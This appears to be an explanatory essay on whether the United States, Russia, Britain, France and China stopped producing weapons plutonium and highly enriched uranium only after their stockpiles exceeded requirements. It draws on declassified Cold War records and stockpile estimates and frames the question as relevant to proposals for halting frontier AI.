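# Did nuclear states stop making fissile material only once they had a surplus, and what does that imply for halting AI?

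## What is a fissile production halt, and when is a stockpile surplus?

Fissile material can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Every nuclear weapon contains some, in the form of plutonium, highly enriched uranium (HEU) or both. Between the late 1980s and 1996, the five oldest nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) stopped making these materials for weapons. All but China have declared that they stopped, and outside analysts widely believe that China did too. All five kept their weapons and most of the material they had already made.

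The halts in fissile production have drawn new interest because of proposals to halt frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Rival powers appear to have stopped making something dangerous that each had valued highly. The obvious objection is that they stopped only when they had more than they needed, and so gave up almost nothing. Whether the objection holds depends on what a government means by "needed", and on some physics.

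### The two materials

When a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. In a bomb, the number of neutrons can double 80 times in a millionth of a second. Fissioning one kilogram of material this way releases as much energy as 18,000 tons of TNT, according to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts from seventeen countries.

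Natural uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a weapon, because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so enrichment plants separate them by mass, which differs by about one percent. Modern plants use gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas so fast that it presses against the wall with more than 100,000 times the force of gravity. The heavier molecules collect slightly closer to the wall, and the machine draws off the lighter fraction. Older plants pumped the gas through thousands of porous barriers, each of which raised the concentration of uranium-235 by a few tenths of a percent at most. Uranium is called highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international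 nuclear inspectorate, treats that level as the minimum for a weapon of practical size. Most weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 percent or more.

Plutonium is made in reactors, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and turns, through two short-lived products, into plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in the reactor for long, some of that plutonium absorbs more neutrons and becomes heavier isotopes, which give off heat and stray neutrons that weapon designers prefer to avoid. Weapon-grade plutonium is therefore more than 90 percent plutonium-239. A chemical plant separates the plutonium from the intensely radioactive spent fuel by remote handling behind heavy shielding, a process called reprocessing. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors is only 50 to 60 percent plutonium-239, but Friess, Kütt and colleagues point out in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*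 that it would also work in a weapon, even one of first-generation design.

A nuclear weapon needs only a small amount of fissile material. The Nagasaki bomb held 6 kg of plutonium, of which about 1 kg fissioned, and the US government has since declassified the fact that 4 kg is enough for a more modern device. A weapon of the same type that relies on uranium needs about three times as much. Most modern warheads contain both materials because they have two stages, in which a fission explosion, usually of plutonium, sets off a second stage containing fusion fuel and often HEU. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated a rough average of 4 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of HEU per warhead by dividing the American and Russian stocks at the end of the Cold War by the number of weapons each side had deployed in the 1980s. These averages are too high if either side held material outside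 its deployed weapons. The panel's estimates for particular designs are 3 to 4 kg of plutonium and 4 to 25 kg of HEU, depending on the yield.

The panel describes making these few kilograms as the main technical barrier to acquiring nuclear weapons. By comparison, the simplest uranium bomb, which fires one piece of HEU into another, is easy enough to make that states have built and stockpiled it without a nuclear test. How much material a state's reactors and enrichment plants have produced therefore limits how many warheads it can have. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's annual count, estimates the arsenals of secretive states partly from how much material each has probably produced.

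The ceiling matters only to a state near it. The United States has far more plutonium than its warheads use, and its current nuclear build-up is late for other reasons. Its new land-based missile, for example, is at least four years behind schedule and about 81 percent over its projected cost. Kristensen and Korda attribute this to poor contractor performance and unrealistic planning.

Fissile material also lasts a long time. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, and uranium-235 decays far more slowly. A state can reuse the plutonium from a retired warhead in a new one decades later, so cutting an arsenal supplies material just as running a reactor does.

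### What a halt stops and what it leaves alone

A production halt is a state's decision to stop making fissile material for weapons, whether the state declares it or outsiders only observe it. A halt leaves existing material and deployed warheads in place, and the state remains free to build more warheads from stored material. The United Kingdom, which had halted long before, announced in 2021 that it was raising the limit on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China's arsenal grew from about 600 to about 620 warheads during 2025.

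To freeze arsenals, governments would have to keep existing stocks out of weapons as well as stop production. In 2014 Pakistan proposed that a treaty do something like this by extending safeguards (inspections to verify that material stays out of weapons) to those stocks. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014), this would leave weapon states with no reserve or working stock to build with, so their arsenals could not grow. None of the five halts went that far.

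A state can also stop producing fissile material for weapons while still producing it for other purposes. The Soviet Union stopped producing HEU for weapons in the late 1980s but kept producing it for civilian and other military uses, as Russia still does. Russian reactors kept producing weapon-grade plutonium until 2010, and a 1997 agreement with the United States bars the use of about 15 tonnes of it in weapons. Friess and colleagues give 2010 as the year Russia stopped, while the Arms Control Association's *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance* gives 1994. Both dates are defensible, since Russia stopped producing plutonium for weapons in 1994 but its last reactor making weapon-grade plutonium ran until 2010.

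Each of these halts was a national decision. A cutoff would be an agreement that binds several states to stop. The main proposal is the Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty, which would ban producing plutonium and HEU for nuclear weapons. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons have already accepted such a ban, so the new obligations would fall on nine states: the five oldest nuclear powers and Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The UN General Assembly called for the treaty in 1993. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states that acts only by consensus, accepted a mandate to negotiate it, but substantive negotiations have never begun. Disputes over verification and over parallel talks on weapons in space first delayed them, and Pakistan's objection later blocked them.

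Support for the idea has weakened, even as an aspiration. The conference that reviews the NPT ended without agreement in May 2026. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that by the last draft, negotiators had removed or weakened references to moratoriums on fissile production, among other passages.

### How much there is

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, published in June 2026, estimates that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them.

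Whether material counts as "available" depends on law and policy, since nearly all of it could physically be used in a bomb. The panel excludes civilian material and military material that a state has promised not to use in weapons. Most of the world's plutonium is left out of the military total for one of these two reasons. The United Kingdom has declared 116.8 tonnes as civilian and France 99.5 tonnes, each many times its military stock.

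At 4 kg per warhead, 140 tonnes of plutonium would supply 35,000 warheads. Kristensen and Korda count about 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles in January 2026, or 12,187 including retired ones awaiting dismantling. So the world's weapon programmes hold roughly three times the plutonium that their warheads contain, though the excess is spread very unevenly among them. The table gives Friess and colleagues' estimates for the start of 2024 and shows how many warheads the plutonium would supply at 4 kg each.

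| State | HEU in or available for weapons (tonnes) | Plutonium in or available for weapons (tonnes) | Warheads that plutonium would supply at 4 kg | Still making plutonium for weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 ± 120 | 88 ± 8 | 22,000 | No |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 | 9,600 | No |
| France | 25 ± 6 | 6 ± 1 | 1,500 | No |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 3.2 | 800 | No |
| China | 14 ± 3 | 2.9 ± 0.6 | 725 | No, on outside estimates |
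| Israel | 0.3 | 0.86 ± 0.1 | 215 | Yes, on outside estimates |
| India | None counted | 0.7 ± 0.16 | 175 | Yes |
| Pakistan | 5.3 ± 1.5 | 0.58 ± 0.2 | 145, plus HEU weapons | Yes |
| North Korea | Uncertain | 0.04 | 10, plus any HEU weapons | Yes |

Every state with more than a tonne of military plutonium has stopped making it, and every state with less than a tonne still makes it. This would be expected if states stop once they have plenty, but the states that stopped are also the five nuclear powers inside the NPT, and their programmes are older than those of the four outside it. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the reason is surplus, treaty membership or age.

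Some of the figures are also uncertain. The estimate of Russian HEU could be off by 120 tonnes either way, which is more than the combined military HEU of all other states except the United States. For France, a 2014 analysis of its old enrichment plant suggested a stock of 6 to 10 tonnes of weapon-grade HEU, compared with the standard estimate of 25. An outsider would reach quite different conclusions about whether France has a surplus depending on which estimate they used.

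### Requirement, surplus and declared excess

A surplus is the part of a fissile material stockpile that exceeds the government's requirement, which is the amount it decides it needs for its present and planned warheads plus a reserve. A surplus can appear because the stockpile grew or because the requirement fell, and a fall in the requirement can create one immediately, without any new production.

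Declared excess is narrower than surplus because it includes only material that a government has formally promised not to use in weapons. A government can have a large surplus and declare none of it. For example, the International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that France recovered material from retired warheads when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s, and has now said it will use this material for new weapons as necessary. The United States and Russia each declared around 50 tonnes of plutonium excess, but both could have declared much more, judging by the number of warheads they keep.

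How easily a state can reverse a declaration of surplus depends on what it then does with the material. Russia mixed 500 tonnes of weapons HEU with less enriched uranium and sold the product as power-plant fuel, which would have to be enriched again to recover the HEU. Almost no plutonium has been made similarly hard to reuse. The International Panel on Fissile Materials calls most of the reduction in weapon plutonium "a change of designation", and most of the American excess is still in the form of weapon components. Russia and the United States had each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, but Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and formally left it in October 2025. The United States ended its own disposal programme in May 2025 and offered the plutonium to industry.

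In every case, the government that owns the material decides what its requirement is. Pavel Podvig (2024), in *Taking stock of the fissile material cut-off treaty process*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats this as the main weakness of any approach built on "excess" material. A state could cite its own security circumstances to justify a stock of virtually any size. To check this, an outside body would have to know how many warheads the state has in service and in reserve, how much material each contains, and how much spare material an arsenal of that size needs. States keep most of this secret. Podvig finds it hard to imagine states accepting a mechanism that sets how much of their own material they must give up, even if these figures were available.

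### Three tests of "enough"

Arguments about whether a state had enough material often slide between three standards, and the answer can change with the standard.

The least demanding test is whether the stock covers the warheads that exist today. Russia passes easily, since its roughly 4,400 stockpiled warheads would use under 18 tonnes of plutonium at 4 kg each and it has about 88 tonnes. China has an estimated 2.9 tonnes, with about 2.5 tonnes of that in its roughly 620 warheads, so it only just passes. The total could be off by 0.6 tonnes, so China may have almost no plutonium in store.

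Governments plan by a more demanding standard, which requires enough material for the planned arsenal plus a reserve. The reserve covers material being processed in factories, replacements for faulty warheads, and possible growth in the plan. China's position looks worse by this standard because Kristensen and Korda expect its arsenal to keep growing over the coming decade. Similarly, the United States in the early Cold War could have had ample material for every existing warhead and still have been far short of what it needed for the warheads it planned to build.

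The remaining test is comparison with a rival, and a state's own plans may not settle whether it passes. In 2014 the International Panel on Fissile Materials cited independent estimates that gave Pakistan 100 to 120 warheads and India 90 to 110, which are roughly equal numbers. Pakistan nevertheless complains of a serious asymmetry in stocks. Much of the worry is over roughly 10 tonnes of plutonium that India has separated from power-reactor fuel and keeps outside international safeguards. At the 5 kg per weapon that the panel assumes for reactor-grade plutonium, this would be enough for close to 2,000 bombs. India intends it as fuel for a new type of reactor, and Podvig thinks its direct use in weapons unlikely. Whether Pakistan has enough then depends on how much weight its planners give to that unlikely use.

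Having enough compared with a rival is also the only standard that two states may be unable to meet at the same time. If each insists on having more than the other, one will always fall short, however much they both produce. Both can be satisfied with rough parity, but only while neither stockpile grows.

### What a halt costs: an invented case

Suppose a state holds 100 tonnes of plutonium, counting what is already in its weapons. It uses 4 kg per warhead and makes 2 tonnes a year. Its government plans an arsenal of 20,000 warheads and wants a reserve half as large again as the material in them. The requirement is

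20,000 × 4 kg × 1.5 = 120 tonnes.

The state is 20 tonnes short of its goal and, at 2 tonnes a year, needs ten more years of production to reach it. Halting now would be a real sacrifice, because the state would forgo enough material for about 3,300 warheads and their share of the reserve.

If the state cuts its plan to 10,000 warheads while its stock and yearly output stay the same, the requirement drops to 60 tonnes. The state then has 40 tonnes to spare, equal to twenty years of output. It can halt production without giving up any material it wanted, and it saves the expense of running the reactors.

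Each planned warhead takes 6 kg of plutonium once the reserve is included, so 100 tonnes supports a plan of about 16,700 warheads. A production halt deprives the government of warheads it wants only if it plans more than that, in which case each extra 6 kg would let it build another. Once the stock passes the requirement, the marginal value of plutonium, meaning what one further kilogram is worth to the state, falls close to zero.

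The state with 40 tonnes to spare still gives up the ability to respond quickly if its plans change. If the government goes back to 20,000 warheads some years later, it will be 20 tonnes short again, with its reactors shut down and perhaps its skilled staff gone. Losing that ability matters more the likelier such a reversal seemed at the time of the halt. And if the state judges itself by a rival with 150 tonnes, its generals may still see a halt as a real sacrifice, even though its own plan has fallen to 10,000 warheads.

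### The claim under test

The claim is that the first five nuclear powers stopped producing fissile material for weapons only because their arsenals were shrinking and their stocks already exceeded their needs, so they gave up little by stopping. On this view, each was on the 10,000-warhead side of the line in the example when it halted, and would not have halted otherwise.

Diplomats make a version of this claim today. Pakistan's delegation told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025 that the main advocates of a cutoff are the few states for which it would be "cost-free", and that a treaty that leaves existing stocks alone is a "non-starter". Pakistan is still producing fissile material and has an obvious interest in making this argument. But Podvig, who has no such interest, makes the related point that a treaty freezing today's disparities in stocks might not trouble nuclear-armed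 states that believe their own stocks cover every conceivable future need.

Because governments set their own requirements, the claim that they stopped only once they had a surplus can easily become true by definition. One could conclude that any state that stopped must have had enough, because otherwise it would have continued. To avoid this, the evidence about a state's requirement has to be independent of the halt. It can come from planning documents, warhead targets and production goals that predate the decision or, where those remain secret, from the size of the arsenal at the time and whether it was growing or shrinking.

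The strongest evidence against the claim that states stopped only once they had a surplus would be a government that halted production while its own plans still called for more material than it had. One clear case among the five would refute it. It would also count against the claim if a state halted first, say because its reactors had become unsafe or too expensive to run, and then lowered its requirement to fit, since the surplus would then be a consequence of the halt.

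A long delay between reaching a surplus and halting production would also complicate the claim. If a state kept producing for ten or twenty years after its stock passed its requirement, the surplus did not cause the halt, even if it was a condition for it, and the cause would have to be sought in what changed at the end of that period. The last kind of evidence comes from after the halts. If a state's requirement rises above its stock again and it still does not restart production, it is accepting a shortage that the claim implies it would refuse to accept.

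## Why did proposals to stop production fail while arsenals were growing?

If states stop making fissile material only once they have enough, proposals to stop should fail as long as any state that has to agree still wants more. From 1956 to 1969, while both superpowers were building up their arsenals, the United States proposed a cutoff under four presidents, and the Soviet Union never accepted. This fits the claim, but American officials favoured a cutoff most when they were furthest ahead, rather than when they had the most material.

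Most of the evidence is in declassified American papers. Burr (2010) collected many of them in *We can't go on the way we are* for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Soviet motives are harder to establish because these papers contain only what Soviet diplomats told Americans and what American intelligence believed.

### A lead worth freezing

In September 1956 Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, proposed that all future fissile material go to non-weapon uses under international inspection. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), objected that "we would have to revise all our war plans". Eisenhower wanted to go ahead anyway. He worried about the economic effects of high federal spending and feared that many more countries would soon build nuclear weapons. He and others at the meeting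 also believed that a cutoff would leave the United States with a "very substantial nuclear capability".

The United States took the idea to the United Nations in January 1957. That August it packaged the cutoff with limits on nuclear tests and armed forces, and insisted that the parts were inseparable. The Soviet Union rejected the package and called for an absolute ban on nuclear weapons instead. In 1958 Eisenhower wrote to ask Nikita Khrushchev, the new head of the Soviet government, to reconsider, but Khrushchev did not change his position.

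By February 1960 Eisenhower was willing to offer the cutoff on its own. At the National Security Council meeting on 18 February, Secretary of State Christian Herter argued that a cutoff would help stop nuclear weapons from spreading and preserve an American stockpile lead that he put at ten to one.

A lead like that shrinks in relative terms if both sides keep producing, even at equal rates. Suppose one state has 10 tonnes and its rival has 1, and each then makes 5 more. The leader is still 9 tonnes ahead, but it now has only 2.5 times as much as its rival instead of 10 times. A cutoff at the start would have preserved the tenfold lead. The leader therefore has the most to gain from a cutoff, and the rival the most to lose, when it comes early.

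### Requirements that never fall

The Defense Department did not think the United States had enough plutonium. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 383d NSC Meeting* (1958), Acting Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles told the council that the minimum plutonium requirement for small tactical weapons would continue to exceed the supply. Designers were making bombs smaller, and a smaller bomb needed more plutonium than a larger one.

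Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates and General Nathan Twining, who had succeeded Radford, similarly argued in 1960 that the cutoff would hinder production of air-defence and anti-missile warheads, which used large amounts of fissile material. Twining (1960), in *Memorandum From Twining to Gates*, also argued more broadly that the United States should keep its advantage in nuclear stockpiles and delivery systems until the communist states could no longer wage war successfully, or until an international body could be trusted to keep the peace. On this view, production was not a proper subject for negotiation.

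The State Department measured sufficiency differently. Two days before the council met, Gerard Smith, its head of policy planning, wrote that the country had "more than enough fissionable material" for the retaliatory missions of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers. By 1960 American plants were making enough for more than 7,000 weapons a year, compared with about 140 in 1950–51. The United States therefore had more than it needed to destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation, but too little if it also wanted to use nuclear warheads to shoot down Soviet bombers and missiles. In the State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Herter and Gates*, Gates admitted that, as far as he knew, neither he nor the Joint Chiefs had enough facts to reach a sound conclusion.

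Eisenhower overruled the Pentagon. Philip Farley, the State Department's atomic energy specialist, reported the decision the next day in *Memorandum From Farley to Merchant*, writing that the only conditions were that inspection be agreed and effectively installed.

A president had now offered to stop production while his military's plans called for more material. If he had stopped, this would be strong evidence against the claim that states stop only once they have a surplus. But he would have had to stop only if Moscow accepted the offer, and Moscow would then have had to stop too, with a much smaller stock.

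### Britain and France

Britain could not hope to match either superpower, so its position better shows whether absolute quantities mattered. In April 1958 British officials told Washington that even a temporary shutdown could mean "economic ruin", because the country badly needed electricity. A month later, at a NATO meeting in Copenhagen, they said Britain could accept a cutoff if it was properly verified and if Washington would "provide us with the material needed to complete our weapons program". Burr thinks the weapons programme was the more basic reason for Britain's objection from the start.

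The British condition was a plain statement of the sufficiency argument. Britain would stop production once it had the material it had planned for, whether that came from its own reactors or an ally's. In July 1958 Britain and the United States signed an agreement, extended in 1959, under which the United States shared weapon designs and fissile material. Even so, British officials said in 1964 that they could not support a cutoff, for "well known reasons". Burr takes this to mean that Britain still depended on American material, which suggests that its programme was not yet complete.

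France was at an even earlier stage. It had tested its first bomb only five days before the council meeting of February 1960. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that month records American officials discussing how to keep France from openly opposing the cutoff. One reassurance was that any agreement would take time to come into force, and France might go ahead with production in the meantime.

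### Ahead by three to one

In April 1961 a Kennedy administration panel under James Perkins, the president of Cornell University, looked more closely at what a cutoff beginning in July 1963 would do. According to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on the Cutoff*, both superpowers' planned uses would "quickly exceed" the stocks they would have by then, so neither would have enough for its plans.

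The panel nevertheless judged that the United States could keep a very substantial ability to retaliate by using 25 to 50 percent of its 1963 stock for strategic weapons. It cited estimates that these weapons would kill 20 to 40 percent of the Soviet population even after a large Soviet surprise attack, if the Soviet Union had no effective missile defence. It declined to say which side would gain overall from a cutoff, because nobody had done the military analysis.

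The Joint Chiefs did that analysis in July 1961. They projected that the United States would have three times as much nuclear material as the Soviet Union by mid-1963, and concluded that a cutoff "would not be disadvantageous". Their conditions were effective verification, freedom to modernise existing weapons, continued production of tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads) and an effective ban on nuclear tests. They expected a cutoff to help the United States in tactical weapons and missile defence, because a Soviet Union short of material would struggle to build much of either. If production continued, the Soviet Union might close the gap in tactical weapons.

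If the Perkins panel was right about planned uses, the Chiefs were prepared to accept a shortage because the Soviet shortage would be worse. How much material a state needs depends partly on what its rival can build, so a limit on both can reduce how much each needs. The Chiefs' willingness to accept a shortage is an exception to the idea that a state must have a surplus before it will consider stopping, though they never had to act on it. Their study assumed that neither side would resume nuclear testing. They warned that a Soviet test would invalidate its results, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that September.

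### Why Moscow refused

A Defense Department paper from November 1961, citing intelligence, predicted that Moscow would refuse a cutoff because it "has not yet met its stockpile requirements" and because it disliked the inspection that would come with one. In February 1964 Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet delegate at the Geneva disarmament talks, asked why Washington should expect Moscow to accept when the United States had been making fissile material for five years longer, according to an American cable. Pakistan makes much the same argument about India today.

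The two explanations are compatible, because a Soviet planner who based the requirement on the American arsenal would have found the Soviet stock too small by either standard. Still, Tsarapkin complained about the American head start rather than any Soviet need, and American officials understood the complaint well enough to offer compensation.

The United States also proposed that each side transfer some of its existing uranium-235 to peaceful uses, and in 1962 it was willing to consider up to 50,000 kg. Equal transfers would have widened the American lead, and American officials had calculated that the Soviet stock would run out first. If the United States held 30 units and the Soviet Union 10, giving up 5 each would turn a three-to-one lead into five to one. Washington later offered to give up 60 units for every 40 from the Soviet Union, but in the same example, transfers of 6 and 4 units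 would still have increased the lead to four to one. Keeping it at three to one would have required a split of 75 to 25.

Some in Washington thought Moscow might accept inferiority because it had no choice. Arthur Barber, a Defense Department official, wrote in 1963, too confidently as it turned out, that Soviet leaders must realise they could not overcome the American advantage in that decade, and probably not in the next.

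### The cutbacks of 1964

The United States and the Soviet Union both announced production cuts in 1964 without a treaty. President Johnson announced reductions in plutonium and enriched uranium in January. On 20 April he announced a further cut in enriched uranium, spread over four years. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the April speech gives the combined reductions as 20 percent for plutonium and 40 percent for enriched uranium. Khrushchev announced cuts in Soviet uranium-235 production at the same time. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, he noted that Johnson had asked beforehand whether he could mention possible parallel Soviet action.

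The Atomic Energy Commission (1965), which produced American fissile material, told Congress in its annual report that it was making the cuts because its studies with the Defense Department indicated that "full-capacity production was no longer needed". It decided to close four of its 14 plutonium reactors and to reduce the electricity used by its enrichment plants from 5,250 to 2,970 megawatts by 1968. The 40 percent cut in enriched uranium was relative to the output it had planned. The cuts fell heavily on workers at the Hanford site in Washington State, where the commission at first expected to eliminate about 24 percent of 8,300 jobs.

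The United States could do all this because its plants could make more than its planners now wanted. It kept its existing stock and ten working reactors, although Johnson also ended HEU production for weapons that year. The closures were also reversible. According to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, said at a White House meeting in January that the government might want to restart the closed reactors, for electricity or for production. The others agreed that this was consistent with Johnson's offer to let international inspectors verify the shutdowns.

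It is harder to explain why Khrushchev felt able to take part, especially if American intelligence was right that the Soviet Union still wanted more material. Part of the explanation is that Moscow promised to make less uranium-235 but not to stop, accepted no inspectors, and could change its mind later. China responded that the United States had deceived the Soviet Union.

The American evidence doesn't show whether the Soviet Union carried out its cuts, because Washington had no reliable way to check. Four years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1968) put the possible error in estimates of total Soviet production at 30 to 40 percent, and said that intelligence could not accurately determine the rate of production. A modest cut could easily have fallen within that margin. Whether or not Moscow made the cuts, its stock kept gaining on the American one.

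### American support fades

In October 1965 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency still believed that the balance of fissile material favoured the United States, but it warned that the Soviet Union could catch up during the 1970s. By the summer of 1968 the agency was struggling to find support for a production cutoff. It wanted Johnson to call for one again to show that the United States took seriously its promise to pursue disarmament under the newly signed Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (Seaborg)*, Seaborg advised Johnson not to do so without further study. He suggested taking credit for existing cuts instead, since the commission had already shut seven of its 14 plutonium reactors and reduced uranium-235 production by two-thirds.

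In August the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a cutoff outright. They conceded that in 1965 they could have judged one advantageous to the United States, within a reasonable margin of risk. Now they were too unsure of both sides' stocks and weapon requirements to rule out a significant disadvantage, and they expected this uncertainty to last five to ten years. The prospect of talks on limiting missiles added to it.

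The disarmament agency had found in its study that, under the cutoffs it examined, the United States would keep its "assured destruction capability", the ability to devastate the Soviet Union in retaliation. The Chiefs recommended ending the study and proposed that in future the main test of a cutoff should be whether the material on hand would meet the nation's forecast weapon requirements.

This policy would allow production to stop only once there was a surplus. It also gave the military something close to a veto, because the military supplied the forecasts. In the same memorandum, the Chiefs stressed that precise weapon requirements were hard to determine, and they wanted any doubt resolved conservatively. A stock would therefore have to be very large to count as a surplus.

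Seaborg wrote in his memoir, in a passage Burr quotes, that the cutoff had become "less advantageous, if advantageous at all" because the American lead was "diminishing rapidly".

American support for stopping production fell during the 1960s, although it should have grown if all that mattered was whether the country had enough material for its own needs. The United States had added years of production to its stock and had shut half its plutonium reactors because it no longer needed their full output. It had also already ended HEU production for weapons, so it had less production left to give up than in 1961. New weapons may explain some of the fall in support, since the Chiefs cited uncertain requirements and Seaborg would mention the Defense Department's needs again in 1969. But those needs had not been enough to keep the closed reactors running.

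A state can evidently want less material and still be unwilling to rule out making more later. The American cutbacks reduced output but left the government free to restore it. A treaty would have removed that freedom, and giving it up looked riskier as the Soviet Union caught up.

President Nixon's National Security Council discussed the cutoff in March 1969. Smith, who now headed the disarmament agency, said the United States still had "quite an edge", and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, questioned it. Nixon and his advisers did not want to be seen abandoning an American proposal, so they left it on the table in Geneva. "Let it rest there," Nixon said. The cutoff then disappeared from the American agenda for years. Moscow revived the idea in 1982 in response to the Reagan administration's build-up.

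### The material that runs out

Tritium provides a test of the surplus claim within the same rivalry and period. It increases the power of nuclear explosions, but unlike plutonium and uranium it decays quickly, with a half-life of about 12 years. A state that stops making it loses around 5.5 percent of its stock every year, so even a large surplus eventually falls below the amount required.

If states will stop producing only what they can do without, we would expect them to refuse to stop producing tritium, which decays, even when they are willing to discuss ending plutonium production. American officials took this position. In late 1959, Charles Coolidge, a lawyer leading an arms control study for Eisenhower, told the National Security Council that a cutoff would make weapons useless within four or five years. State Department officials thought he was wrong, and about three-quarters of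 the tritium would in fact remain after five years. They also pointed out that their proposal did not cover tritium.

Eisenhower worried less than his advisers about losing tritium. He argued that the loss would weaken Soviet weapons too and so reduce Moscow's ability to destroy the United States. But the revised American position of March 1960 explicitly excluded tritium. The Perkins panel also assumed that tritium production would continue at the level needed to maintain existing stocks. It warned that without this production, the United States would have to retire important weapons or redesign them to perform less well. The Joint Chiefs preferred to keep tritium out of the negotiations, partly because they could not say in advance how much the country would need.

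The tritium exclusion supports the surplus claim, but there are other possible reasons for it. The State Department's text of the Perkins report says that a tritium shortage would probably hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union, which could also explain the exclusion. The Chiefs also expected tritium to complicate inspection. And halting tritium production is a bigger concession than halting plutonium production, because it gradually weakens existing weapons. The exclusion therefore shows most directly that American officials wanted to keep the arsenal they had.

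### Propaganda and inspection

All of this assumes that the proposals were serious, but Burr concludes that they were largely non-negotiable and part of Cold War propaganda on both sides. A good deal of evidence supports him. In 1958 a CIA representative praised the State Department's disarmament proposals for the impression they would make on allies and uncommitted countries. George McGhee, Smith's successor at policy planning, thought in 1961 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept a cutoff linked to non-proliferation, "but our public posture would be improved". After the Paris summit collapsed in May 1960, Herter expected further disarmament talks to be "sterile and futile". According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that discussion, Eisenhower agreed to continue the talks and wanted the Soviets, not the United States, to make them futile.

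The propaganda reading makes American statements of support less reliable as evidence of what Washington would have given up. It fits less well with the arguments inside the government. Gates and Twining fought the proposal partly because they feared that world opinion would push the United States into a moratorium, and Eisenhower overruled them in a secret meeting, where he had no public audience. Propaganda also does not explain by itself why Moscow refused. The proposal was useful as propaganda because the Soviet Union could be expected to reject a plan that froze a large American lead.

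Inspection was an obstacle less tied to the size of stockpiles. The Perkins panel wanted 350 inspectors inside the Soviet Union, with access to suspected secret sites as well as declared plants. It thought such a system could limit cheating to about 2 percent of the Soviet stock per year. Eisenhower saw the inspections as a benefit in themselves because they would open up "broad access all through the Soviet Union". A government that relied on secrecy had an obvious reason to refuse, whatever the size of its stock. When Johnson offered in 1964 to allow inspection of some closed American reactors, Khrushchev ignored the offer in his reply. The Soviet ambassador remarked that his country's traditional policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the source notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

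The United States gradually asked for less inspection. Its June 1964 plan still required complete access to reprocessing plants, but inspectors would stay outside enrichment plants and monitor their electricity use and the uranium going in and out. In 1968 the disarmament agency proposed relying on the International Atomic Energy Agency for declared sites and on American intelligence for hidden ones. The Joint Chiefs opposed the cutoff itself, but in the same memorandum they accepted this change on condition that the United States could withdraw at once if it detected a secret plant.

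Inspection and the American lead are difficult to separate as obstacles to Soviet agreement, because every American cutoff proposal would have required inspections and frozen that lead. The closest thing to a test came in April 1964, when the Soviet Union could announce a limit without admitting inspectors. It agreed to make less uranium-235 but did not offer to stop.

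## Were the halts of 1987 to 1996 declared because stocks were surplus?

On 7 April 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev said in London that the Soviet Union would stop making weapons-grade uranium that year, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gorbachev Halts Uranium Output*. In 1964 Khrushchev had offered only to make less of it. By February 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all declared that they had stopped making fissile material for weapons. China had told Washington privately that it had stopped too, according to the arms-control specialists Steve Fetter and Frank von Hippel in *A Step-by-step Approach to a Fissile Cutoff*.

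The superpowers were retiring thousands of warheads in these years, so the timing fits the claim that states stop only once they have a surplus. But several of the states that declared halts had stopped making plutonium, highly enriched uranium or both long before, and the United States closed its production reactors because they were dangerous.

### Dates and declarations

The dates and stocks in the table come mainly from the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The American warhead figure for 1992 comes from *Rethinking Plutonium* (1992), by the Energy Research Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council, two environmental groups. The Russian HEU figure is based on a remark Russia's atomic energy minister made in 1993.

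| State | HEU for weapons ended | Plutonium for weapons ended | Halt declared | Peak arsenal (warheads) | Arsenal at the declaration | Stock after the halt (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1964 | 1988 | July 1992 | 31,255 (1967) | About 12,200 active, as projected for late 1992 | HEU 741 (1996); weapon-grade plutonium 81 (2009) |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | By 1989 | 1994 | HEU in April 1989, both by 1995 | About 45,000 (1986) | Not disclosed; falling since the late 1980s | HEU about 1,250 (1993); weapon-grade plutonium 128 ± 8 (2020) |
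| United Kingdom | 1962 | By 1995 | April 1995 | About 500 | Not disclosed | HEU 21.9 (2002); plutonium 7.6 (1998) |
| France | June 1996 | 1992 | Plutonium in May 1993, both in February 1996 | About 540 (1992) | Not disclosed | HEU 10 to 25, disputed; plutonium 4.9 ± 1 (2020) |
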